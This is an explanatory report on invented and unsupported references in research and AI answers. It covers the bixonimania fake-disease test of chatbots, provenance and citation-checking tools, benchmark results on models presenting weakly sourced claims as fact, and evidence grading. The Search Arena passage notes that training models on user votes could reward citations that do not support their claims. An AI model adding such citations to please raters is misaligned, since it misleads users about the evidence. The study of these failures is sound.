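Topaz and colleagues also mention changes in indexing. If PubMed Central added journals with weaker checks, its rate of invented references could have risen even if authors worked as before. Indexing changes there can't explain the rise on arXiv or at the computer science conferences. AI is therefore the most likely main cause of the increase, but not of every invented reference. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar, where an author could copy the reference without using AI.

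### Invented references and evidence laundering

When a peer-reviewed journal publishes an invented reference, it can make a claim with no evidence look well supported. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Of the 30 reviewers who answered a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 said that they don't check references thoroughly.

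The counts don't measure how much harm invented references do, because they don't record which claims the references supported or whether those claims were true. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* audit should have separated references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. Two former journal editors argued in *The Lancet* for retracting any paper with an invented reference. Topaz, however, thinks journals should retract a paper only if the invented references are central to its conclusions, and correct it otherwise. As an example of a paper to retract, he gives one in which 18 of 30 references were fake.

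Invented references are also much rarer than unsupported citations. Even the higher estimate for PubMed Central is 0.27% of references, whereas Baethge and Jergas estimated that 8.0% of quotations in medical texts seriously misrepresent their source or have no support in it. The first figure is a share of references and the second a share of quotations, but that difference is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap. Zhao and colleagues describe real references that don't support the claim as the more prevalent problem, and Hosseini calls inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations the "bigger and more important problem".

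Researchers count invented references partly because the alternatives are much harder. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), which also looked for invented references in papers from leading conferences, notes that AI errors are difficult to judge from a paper's technical statements.

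## Weak claims traced from source to later citation

Tracing a claim from one document to the next can show how it got into a journal, which counts of bad references can't. Tracing is hard when nobody knows where the claim started. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, avoided that problem by inventing a disease. In early 2024 her team began writing about "bixonimania", an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Nobody has ever had the disease, so the citations that followed can't be traced back to any evidence.

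| Date | What happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The team describes the disease on the blogging site Medium | How many people read the posts |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real | Which pages their answers came from |
| 26 April 2024 | The team posts a first preprint | Whether any chatbot used it that month |
| 6 May 2024 | The team posts a second preprint | Who read it before citing it |
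| 27 November 2024 | An article in the journal *Cureus* cites the second preprint | How its authors found the preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article | Which other references the editors objected to |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint | How many copies are still online |

### A preprint that nobody should have believed

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), lists three invented authors, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. The first author's full name translates roughly as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The methods section says the team recruited "fifty made-up individuals", and the funding statement thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Osmanovic Thunström also made the disease's name a clue, choosing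 it because "mania" is a psychiatric term that no doctor would use for an eye condition, according to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*.

A reader who missed the jokes could still have rejected the study on its methods. It defines blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red. It sorts participants into skin types such as Q and Z, although the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. Participants were supposedly assigned to groups at random, but the exposed group started with an average pigmentation score of 7 and the control group with 4. The exposed group's average then rose by 3 points on a scale that stops at 10, so nearly everyone in it must have given the maximum score.

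The reference list is suspicious too. Three of its nine entries have "bixonimania" in the title, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published anything about the disease. These entries make a newly invented disease look like one that other researchers were already studying. Software that looks up titles could have flagged the entries.

### Where the chatbots could have found it

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition. Smithsonian magazine's source for these answers is Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 report in *Nature*.

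The dates suggest that chatbots picked up the disease at least partly from the blog posts, although several accounts say this happened within weeks of the fake studies going online. By the end of April, the blog posts had been up for weeks, while the first preprint had been online for at most four days. The second preprint appeared in May, so it can't have influenced any answer given in April.

The speed also suggests that some chatbots found the disease by searching the web. Companies train a model on text collected beforehand, and training and release usually take months, but a chatbot with web search can use a new page as soon as the search engine lists it. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how text from the web ends up in a model's training data, though she mentions both routes in her interview with Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It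 failed miserably*. Without a record of what each chatbot retrieved, nobody can say which route produced a particular answer.

The wording of the questions also matters. Some questions mentioned bixonimania by name, which implies that it exists. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out other conditions and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. This is still a serious failure, because a worried patient might have the same conversation, but it differs from offering a fake disease as the first diagnosis.

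According to NDTV, the chatbot Perplexity also said that the disease affected one person in 90,000. Nurse.org's *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that Perplexity told a user that 90,000 people worldwide had it. The two figures are consistent, because one in 90,000 of the world's roughly 8.1 billion people is about 90,000 people. The second figure could be a conversion of the first, a misreading that happened to be right, or a separate answer.

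The second preprint calls the disease "very rare" and gives no prevalence. Perplexity may have made the number up, or it may have found it in the team's first blog post, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" Either way, a reader who found both the preprint's description and Perplexity's number could take them for two estimates that agree, though neither is based on any actual case.

### One sentence in a medical journal

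The disease first appeared in the peer-reviewed literature about seven months after the first chatbot answers about it. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) is a study of 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes, at a hospital in India. Its discussion section says that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". It adds that research on the mechanism "is underway", and cites the second preprint.

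The preprint said only that further research was "warranted". Banchhor and colleagues changed that to "underway", which implied that scientists were already studying the disease. They also left out that the disease was supposed to be very rare. Their sentence doesn't mention that the source is a preprint, though the web address in the reference list shows it.

This reference would pass most automated checks. The preprint existed, its link worked, and its title and authors matched the reference. The page also claimed a link between blue light and the disease. A checker that compared the sentence with the page might have flagged "underway", but it would have found support for the rest. The fault was in the source itself, and finding it required reading the methods or the funding statement.

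Before this sentence, Banchhor and colleagues argue that long screen time contributes to dark circles. In their study, patients with mild cases averaged 3.1 hours of screen time and those with severe cases averaged 6.6. This is an association, the study had no control group, and only 11 of the 250 patients had severe cases. Citing a randomised trial on blue light makes the causal explanation look better supported, but the trial never took place. The article's conclusions don't mention bixonimania, so they don't depend directly on the fake reference.

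Three authors cited a fake study, and the journal published the citation. NDTV treats this as evidence that researchers were relying on references generated by AI. That is possible, but nothing in the article shows it. The authors could have found the preprint with an ordinary search for blue light and eyelid pigmentation and read only its abstract, which doesn't mention Sideshow Bob or made-up individuals.

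Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article then made chatbots more confident about the disease, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. If she is right, the claim passed from AI answers into the literature and back. This is plausible, since agents in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues trusted a false claim more when it looked like a paper. But nobody has shown that it happened in this case. Chatbots had called the disease real months before the article appeared, and she describes no comparison of their answers before and after it.

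### The retraction and the later answers

*Cureus* retracted the article 16 months after publishing it. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal acted after *Nature* asked about the article. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), the article had three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and the editors no longer had confidence in "the accuracy or provenance of the work". The authors disagreed with the decision.

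The notice doesn't identify the other two references. One may be a paper on the history of the concept of stress, which the article cites for a statement about eyelid darkening in Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder. Three irrelevant references out of 13 would be a better reason to doubt the authors' care than one sentence about a fake disease. The notice doesn't mention any problem with the patient data.

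The preprint server withdrew the preprint even later. Its notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), cites "fabricated and non-authentic content" and dates the withdrawal to 10 April 2026, three days after the *Nature* report. The preprint had been online for 23 months. Its label said that it was not peer reviewed, but not that the study was a hoax.

Shortly before *Nature* published its report, ChatGPT told the magazine that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". When asked again a few days later, it said the disease was real. OpenAI said its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information, while Google said Gemini's early answers came from an older model.

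NDTV reports that chatbots began to correct themselves after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public. Better models may be part of the reason, but the web had also changed. A search for bixonimania now returns news stories about the hoax, and the disease has its own Wikipedia page. A chatbot that repeats those pages will give the right answer even if it is no better at recognising a fake study. Testing whether chatbots have become better at that would require a new fake disease that nobody had exposed.

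### How news reports changed the story

The story of the hoax also changed as journalists repeated it. Smithsonian magazine, NDTV, Tangermann and Nurse.org all rely on the *Nature* report for what the chatbots said in 2024, so they don't independently confirm it. Readers can compare the preprint, the *Cureus* article and the two notices directly with what journalists wrote about them.

The most quoted clue is the sentence "this entire paper is made up". Smithsonian magazine, following *Nature*, says that it appeared in at least one of the preprints, while NDTV and Nurse.org attribute it to "the papers". The second preprint, which Banchhor and colleagues cited, doesn't contain it. Readers of the NDTV and Nurse.org accounts would conclude that the three researchers had overlooked an explicit admission. The preprint they cited had only scattered jokes, though these should still have been enough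 to warn them.

NDTV and Nurse.org also say that the *Cureus* article cited more than one of the fake preprints, but its reference list contains only one. Tangermann writes that *Nature* contacted a journal about "several papers" that mentioned the disease. The retraction notice concerns a single paper with three irrelevant references, so he may have mistaken the number of references for the number of papers. Other papers may have cited the preprints, but none of these reports names one.

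Nurse.org's headline makes the strongest claim, that ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands". The article gives no count of people who received the diagnosis. It does say that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, which may explain the headline's "thousands". A research agent that read only search snippets would see the headline and could report thousands of false diagnoses.

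None of these errors changes the main finding, and some are trivial. They happened within weeks or months, in articles warning readers about unreliable information, even though the original documents or archived copies were available to check.

### Why one case can't give a rate

Osmanovic Thunström hopes that reviewers stopped other papers that cited bixonimania, but says she has no way of knowing. Nobody can calculate how often a claim like this gets through without knowing how many authors, reviewers and chatbots rejected it. Journalists also covered the hoax because it worked, and few people would have heard of it if every chatbot had dismissed the disease.

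The case was unusual in two ways that had opposite effects on how easily the false claim could spread. The name was new, so a search for it would have returned little except the team's own pages, and nothing contradicted them. A false claim about a well-known disease would have to compete with better sources. But the jokes about Sideshow Bob gave readers more chances to notice that something was wrong than ordinary weak claims do. Measuring how often false claims are accepted would require planting many of them, of different kinds, and recording every rejection and success. Zhu and colleagues could do that inside a closed test of research agents, but doing it in the medical literature would put false advice in front of patients.

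## Tracking where a claim came from, and whether readers check

The reference to bixonimania in *Cureus* led to a real preprint that made the claim, but the reference did not show that the preprint's trial had never taken place. A provenance record is meant to prevent this by linking a claim to the exact passage, document and root evidence behind it. Most tools keep only part of such a record. Some confirm that the cited source exists, others also point to the supporting passage, and a few try to follow the claim back to the original data.

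### Confirming that the source exists

The surest way to prevent invented references is to stop the model from writing references at all. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a method with four steps:

1. The database gives every passage a unique identifier, which stays attached when a search returns the passage.
2. The model writes its answer and puts only an identifier after each claim, with no author, title or date.
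3. Ordinary code, not a language model, checks that each identifier belongs to a passage that the search returned.
4. The code replaces each identifier with the full reference from the database.

The model can't invent an author or a title because it never writes one, and if it makes up an identifier, the code finds no match. But the model can still put a real identifier after the wrong sentence, and the code will then fill in a correctly formatted reference to a paper that doesn't support the claim.

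The method also needs a fixed collection of documents with reliable records. An agent that searches the open web doesn't have one, and the web contains many references to works that don't exist. Google Scholar, for example, creates entries for some works it can't find, using details from other papers' reference lists. Tay looked into one non-existent paper that had 43 citations on Google Scholar, some from articles dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The free version of ChatGPT answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, but its answer depended on the prompt.

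OpenScholar is an open-source system that searches a fixed collection of 45 million open-access papers in full text, according to Ai2's *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented LMs* (2026). Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026), the press release for the article in *Nature*, says that the system also checks and revises its own drafts. On correctness, it scored 6.1% higher than GPT-4o and 5.5% higher than PaperQA2, another tool for summarising literature.

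The release also says that GPT-4o hallucinated citations 78–90% of the time, while OpenScholar's citation accuracy was similar to that of human experts. These results may not be directly comparable, because a citation can be inaccurate without being invented. GPT-4o is also an old model now. OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than the experts' in about 50–70% of comparisons, but their length may explain part of that. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the experts' answers averaged 424 words, compared with 706 and 1,447 for the two versions of OpenScholar.

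Limiting a tool to a fixed collection of papers doesn't keep out weak ones. ScholarQA, an Ai2 tool that builds on OpenScholar, referenced most of the retracted papers in *MIT Technology Review*'s test. Those papers are real, so checking that they exist would not have flagged them.

On the open web, software can at least test whether links work. Rao and colleagues built a tool called urlhealth that requests each page and, if it is missing, looks for an archived copy. They let three models use the tool to check and correct their own links while answering 435 expert questions.

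| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool | Links the tool couldn't classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The true rates with the tool are probably a little higher. Paywalls and blocks on automated visitors account for many of the links the tool couldn't classify. When the researchers opened 600 such links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, about 1–3% of the links were still broken.

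GPT-5.1 gave 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the researchers' larger audit, so it may have improved partly by citing fewer links. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers didn't work.

Rao and colleagues checked whether the new links worked, but not whether the new pages supported the claims. A model may replace an invented link with a live page on the same topic that still doesn't support the claim.

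Checking references to papers is harder than checking links, because a real work may be missing from every index. İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) names workshop papers, theses and technical reports as common examples. CiteTracer, a checker that queries eight scholarly databases, can also fail to find a real work when a database limits the number of requests. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), which introduces CiteTracer, advises editors to verify flagged references by hand before acting on them.

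### Pointing to the passage

A link to a 30-page paper leaves the reader to find the supporting sentence. Some tools therefore let the user click on a statement and see the source text behind it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a research system of the same name at NASA. It goes further by splitting both the answer and the source papers into single claims and matching them. The user can then see which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer left out.

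Splitting text into claims introduces errors, and a tool can't check a claim it hasn't extracted. In a test on 50 biomedical abstracts, PaperTrail's extraction method found 88% of the claims that people had marked. On 50 paragraphs from another dataset, it found 62% of the reference claims, though a language model had written those claims.

Matching numbers is easier. ScientistOne, an AI system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, tags every sentence that contains a number with the line of the experiment's log that the number came from. Software then checks that the two agree to within 5%. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports that 627 of 639 numerical claims in 15 papers passed, and that at most four of the 12 failures were real mismatches. The log line is also the root evidence, because the system ran the experiment itself. But the check covers only the number, so a sentence that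 misdescribes the right number could still pass.

For ordinary citations, software has to judge whether a passage supports a sentence, but citing sentences are often hard to check this way. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) points out that one sentence may combine several claims, include background that the source was never meant to support, or describe a result from a different angle. For example, in the sentence "Budgets are tight, but AI tools save time for 60% of firms," only the second half needs support from the cited survey. A checker that looks for support for the whole sentence would fail it partly because the survey doesn't support the first half. The paper's checker therefore rewrites the claim before retrieving evidence and judging the citation.

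Rao and colleagues cite results for two tools that check whether sources support claims. SemanticCite classified 84% of citations correctly. CiteGuard scored 68% on attributing claims to the right source, compared with 70% for people.

The usefulness of an 84% accurate checker depends on how many citations are wrong to begin with. Suppose it is right 84% of the time, whether or not the source supports the claim. In 100 quotations from medical papers, about eight would be seriously wrong. The checker would catch about seven of them, but it would also flag about 15 of the 92 sound ones, so two thirds of its warnings would be false. In an AI report with 50 unsupported citations out of 100, it would catch 42 and wrongly flag only eight. If the agent then deleted every flagged claim, it would lose eight supported claims, but the share of claims with support would rise from 50% to 84%.

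Even a perfect passage checker would approve the preprint as a source for the 60% figure in the vendor example, because the preprint contains that figure.

### Following a claim back to its root evidence

Software could easily trace the 60% figure back to the vendor's survey if each document recorded the sources of its claims in a machine-readable form. Standards for such records have existed for more than a decade.

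The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published one called PROV in 2013. PROV describes entities such as documents and datasets, the activities that produce them, and the people, organisations or programs responsible. It also describes how these are related, for example that one document "was derived from" another. If the blogger recorded that the post was derived from the survey, and later authors did the same for their sources, a program could trace all three sources in the last report back to the same 120 customers.

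A nanopublication applies the same idea to a single claim. It contains the claim, the evidence or method behind it, and details of who created the record and when. For the survey result, it would include the claim that 72 of 120 customers said the tool "may have" saved time, the vendor's survey as the source, and the name of the person who entered it. Anyone who reused the claim could cite that record instead of a sentence in a blog.

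Both formats depend on people filling them in honestly, and most web pages have no such record. Even a complete record can be worthless: one for bixonimania would have pointed to a randomised trial, because the preprint described one.

Some AI systems keep simpler records of their own. SCEPTER, which turns medical papers into recommendations, requires every recommendation to link to a claim and every claim to link to a publication. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) explains that when the system merges duplicate claims, it keeps the links to all the papers, so that a recommendation can reflect "multiple independent sources". But two reviews that repeat one trial would still leave two links, because the system traces claims only as far as the papers they appear in.

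SurveyGen-I, which writes literature surveys, traces claims one step further back. It scans each retrieved passage for citations, uses a model to identify which ones lead to an original contribution, and adds the original paper's abstract to the material for the draft (*SurveyGen-I*, 2025). This should reduce second-hand citations, but it would not have reached the vendor's survey, which is two steps behind the preprint. An abstract may also leave out the detail that matters.

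*Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) presents a detector that follows longer chains. It starts from one citation, collects the papers behind it up to a set number of steps back, and has a model check each step for distortion. More distant papers are harder to find, though. *LINEAGE* (2026) tested how well search methods find papers connected through comparisons of their experimental results. The share of connected papers among the first 20 search results fell rapidly as the number of steps between papers increased.

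On the open web, a tracing tool also has to work out who copied whom. Links and quotations show the connection directly, publication dates show the direction, and similar wording can reveal copying when there is no link. Any of these clues can be missing or wrong. İlter suggests that chimeric references, which mix real titles and authors, could help because the same unusual mixture is unlikely to arise twice by chance.

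### Whether models use the record

Even a complete record helps only if the model writing the answer uses it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested this on 12 models with 100 invented claims, such as the founding date of a fictional town. For each claim, a model read five pages that all led back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. In 96 matched cases, independent primary records supported the claim.

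Seven of the models presented the weakly sourced claims as established fact in 29–96% of cases. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5%, and they still accepted 79–100% of the well-supported claims.

The researchers then removed the clues in the wording by writing every page in the same neutral style. They changed only which pages cited which, so that the pages traced back to either one original source or two independent ones.

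| Model | Called the claim established, one shared origin | Called the claim established, two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Only the first three models clearly responded to the pattern of citations. Claude Haiku had done well in the main test because it detected when a source's claim was labeled a guess, not because it detected that the pages shared a source. The vendor's survey has no such label, so a model like Haiku could easily miss the problem.

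Giving a model more of the record didn't always help. When GPT-4o-mini received a full list of which page cited which, it still presented the claim as established in 22 of 30 cases. Naming the original source as well reduced this to 6 cases. When the researchers told the model what kind of evidence the claim rested on, it made no such errors.

A correct judgement can also get lost when one agent passes its work to another. GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak cases when asked directly. When it then answered from its own written summary, without the pages, it classified 76 of the 100 claims as established. Attaching its verdict to the summary reduced that number to 3. With correct verdicts from Claude Opus attached, four cheaper models made no errors in 400 weak cases and accepted all 384 well-supported ones.

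This approach depends on accurate verdicts, because the cheaper models accepted the verdicts they received. The researchers also tried a poor judge that sometimes labelled weak claims as independent. In the 164 cases with a wrong label, the models called the claim established 159 times. The test was easier than real research in that every page stated its sources, and it did not include GPT-6 or reports with more than one claim.

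### Retraction alerts and the four faults

A retraction alert is a much simpler kind of provenance tracking. The software looks up each cited paper's DOI in a list of retractions and warns the author if it finds a match. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) introduces an open-source manuscript checker that uses the Retraction Watch database, which has more than 60,000 entries.

A retraction alert can't appear before the journal acts. Until *Cureus* retracted the article that mentioned bixonimania, a lookup would have found nothing wrong with it. A simple lookup also gives no warning to an author who cites only a review that relies on a retracted study. Blogs and vendor surveys rarely have a DOI, and nobody formally retracts them.

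The table shows how each check deals with the four faults.

| Check | Invented reference | Unsupported citation | Weak source presented as strong | Dependent sources counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Catches most | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| A passage supports the claim | Catches, because there is no passage | Catches many | Misses | Misses |
| The claim leads back to root evidence | Catches | Catches changes made along the chain | Shows what the source rests on, without judging it | Catches if the links are complete |
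| Retraction alert | Misses | Misses | Catches retracted papers only | Misses |

Existence and passage checks have the best test results, but they do almost nothing to address the last two faults. Published tests of full tracing mainly use artificial cases.

### How often readers check

People rarely open the sources of an AI answer in everyday searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed browsing data that 900 US adults had agreed to share for March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. Users clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

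Google called the study's methodology flawed and its searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The method does have weak points. Pew collected the summaries in April by repeating the March searches, so some may have differed from what users saw, and it recorded only the first three links in each. On the other hand, if a link appeared in both the summary and the search results, Pew counted any click on it as a click on the summary. These problems could change the 1% somewhat, but only a very large error would mean that checking is common. The more important limit is that many searches need no checking, and someone who asks for a research report might well look at more of its sources.

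*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found more checking, but it counted moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address as a check. About 300 paid participants put their own questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. Some participants saw relevant links, and others saw links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and those who did may not have read the source.

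Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. One citation raised trust as much as five. Participants trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant links. When they had looked at a random link's address, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 compared with 7.73). This suggests that even a brief look can help, but people who checked may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show that checking caused the lower ratings.

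In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links increased participants' trust in AI search results and their willingness to share them, and the increase was the same whether or not the links were valid. The result may differ from the smaller experiment's because of how the bad links looked. A random link taken from another person's question often has an obviously unrelated address, whereas a broken or invented link can look right until someone clicks it.

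Users also seem to prefer answers with more citations when they compare two side by side. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from anonymous AI search models. They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which in simplified form is

log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (citations in A − citations in B)

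In about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model judge whether each cited page supported its claim. Users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. One extra standardised unit of supporting citations multiplied the odds of winning by 1.34 (e^β, with β = 0.29), and one extra unit of irrelevant citations multiplied them by 1.31 (β = 0.27).

These are correlations, and users may have liked something else about heavily cited answers, such as their length or detail. But a company that trained its models on votes like these could reward citations that don't support the claims they accompany.

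### What readers do with a better record

Better provenance tools don't necessarily change what people do. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 researchers at NASA to improve two AI-written drafts about papers on Mars exploration. Each participant worked on one draft with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler interface that showed the source text behind a sentence.

With PaperTrail, average trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. To measure how much participants relied on the draft, the researchers calculated

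reliance = 1 − (number of words changed / length of the longer version)

after removing common words such as "the". If a participant changed 50 words of a 200-word draft, for example, reliance would be 0.75. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, which is no significant difference. Participants trusted the text less but kept just as much of it.

Participants had about 20 minutes per task and a slow system, and more than half mentioned the lack of time. They also found PaperTrail harder to use, so they might have edited more with more time and practice. The measure of editing counts changed words rather than corrected errors, so fixing one serious mistake would score almost the same as fixing nothing. The researchers excluded some people who rushed through the tasks without using the tools, so ordinary users may check even less.

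### Whether software can check for readers

If readers won't check, software could do it for them. It can test every link in a long report, and the tool by Rao and colleagues is only 83 lines of code. The PaperTrail result suggests that such checks should take effect before the report reaches the reader. An agent can remove a doubtful claim or search for a better source, whereas a warning beside the claim leaves that work to a reader who is short of time.

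Automatic checking works best on problems that don't require judgement, such as a dead link or a number that doesn't match. It is less reliable when a model has to decide what a source means. A checker may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the report, especially if it runs on that same model. It may also use the same bad sources, as the agent that checked DeerFlow's reports could.

A "verified" label could also mislead readers as links do, by making them trust a report when the software had only confirmed that the cited pages existed. Labels can have unexpected effects too. When Li and Aral highlighted parts of an AI answer to show the model's confidence, people trusted the answer less, even when the highlighting indicated high confidence. A label would at least have to state what the software checked. For the 60% claim, it could accurately read "The cited page contains this figure,"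 which would make clear that the check went no further.

Software can therefore do most of the routine checking that readers skip, but a person still has to examine the claims that a decision depends on. A company deciding whether to buy the vendor's tool, for example, would have to open the survey to see that the vendor asked only its own customers.

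## Grading the evidence behind a claim

A buyer who follows the citation chain back to the vendor's survey still has to decide how much 72 answers can prove, and can't determine that from a provenance record. An evidence grade is a rating, made by explicit rules, of how much confidence a body of evidence warrants. The rules require the rater to give reasons, so a reader who disagrees with the rating can say which reason is wrong.

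### How GRADE works

The most widely used grading system in medicine is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. Reviewers use it to rate how certain they are about an effect, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure. High certainty means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate means it is probably close, low means it may be substantially different, and very low means it is probably substantially different.

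Randomised trials start at high, because assigning patients to treatments by chance makes the groups similar in other respects. Observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens to people who did or didn't get a treatment, normally start at low, since the two groups may have differed from the beginning. Reviewers can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons:

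- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency, when studies get different results for no clear reason
- indirectness, when the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the claim
- imprecision, when the studies had too few people to give a narrow estimate
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished

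The review protocol *Impact of clinical decision support systems (cdss) on clinical outcomes* (2025) has a typical grading plan. Trials start with a high rating, which reviewers lower for problems such as bias, inconsistency or imprecision.

Reviewers can also raise a rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if a higher dose goes with a larger effect, or if the likely biases would have made the effect look smaller than it is. For example, the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer can be rated well above low, even though no trial has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking. Smokers get lung cancer at more than ten times the rate of non-smokers, and heavier smokers get it more often.

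GRADE rates the body of evidence on one outcome rather than a single document. Five trials of a drug might give high certainty that it relieves pain but low certainty about whether it prevents deaths, because few patients in any of them died. Certainty can also be low when the evidence includes an excellent trial, if four other good trials contradict it. A rater therefore has to look for studies that a report left out. Someone who graded only the four supportive papers in Greenberg's beta amyloid network would have missed six with conflicting data.

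### Business statistics and AI research

Business statistics have no grading system as established as GRADE, and few of them come from randomised trials. Readers can still use GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating as questions to ask about these statistics. The same questions suit AI research, where controlled tests of models are common but trials of people using AI are rarer.

| Reason for lowering | Question for a business statistic | Question for a test of AI models |
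|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Did anyone measure the outcome, or only ask for opinions? | Could the models have seen the answers in training? |
| Inconsistency | Do unconnected organisations get similar figures? | Does the result hold for other models and prompts? |
| Indirectness | Do the respondents resemble the firms in the claim? | Has a newer model replaced the one tested? |
| Imprecision | How many people answered? | How many tasks and repeated runs were there? |
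| Publication bias | Would the company have published a bad result? | Did the developer choose which results to release? |

For example, Onweller and colleagues found that two models cited less accurately as they searched more. An adapted grading system could start this evidence at high certainty, because the researchers ran the same models at several search limits. The evidence would lose one level for indirectness, because two models may not represent agents in general, and another for imprecision, because the paper doesn't report how many citations were judged at each limit. That leaves low certainty that searching more makes research agents less accurate.

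### The vendor survey as a claim ledger

A claim ledger is a table that records the evidence behind each important claim in a report. This is the entry for the invented 60% figure.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | 60% of firms save time with the tool |
| Root evidence | The vendor's survey of its own customers |
| Sample | 120 customers, of whom 72 agreed; no comparison group |
| Original wording | The tool "may have" saved time |
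| Independent roots | One, although the last report cites three sources |
| Grade | Very low |
| Sentence the evidence supports | In a vendor's survey, 72 of 120 customers said its tool "may have" saved them time. |

GRADE wasn't designed for customer surveys, so this grade is based on its reasoning, not its official rules. The survey is observational, so its evidence starts at low. It drops to very low because the survey collected opinions instead of timing any work. It would drop another level for indirectness, since the claim is about firms in general, but very low is the bottom of the scale.

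The small sample is a lesser problem than who answered. If the 120 had been a random sample of customers, the 95% confidence interval around 60% would run from about 51% to 69%. But suppose the vendor had invited 1,000 customers and 880 hadn't replied. The share agreeing among all 1,000 could then be anywhere from 7%, if none of those 880 would have agreed, to 95%, if all of them would have. Surveying more customers in the same way would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't remove the uncertainty about those who don't reply.

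A claim graded very low may still be true. The tool may save a great deal of time, but this survey can't show it. Better evidence could come from three firms with no ties to the vendor, if each gave the tool to a random half of its staff and timed everyone on the same tasks. That evidence would have three independent roots. Its grade would start at high and might drop to moderate, because three firms can't represent all firms.

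The grade also depends on the claim. The same survey is reasonable evidence of what these customers answered, so the last row of the ledger can be stated plainly, without "research suggests".

### Models as graders

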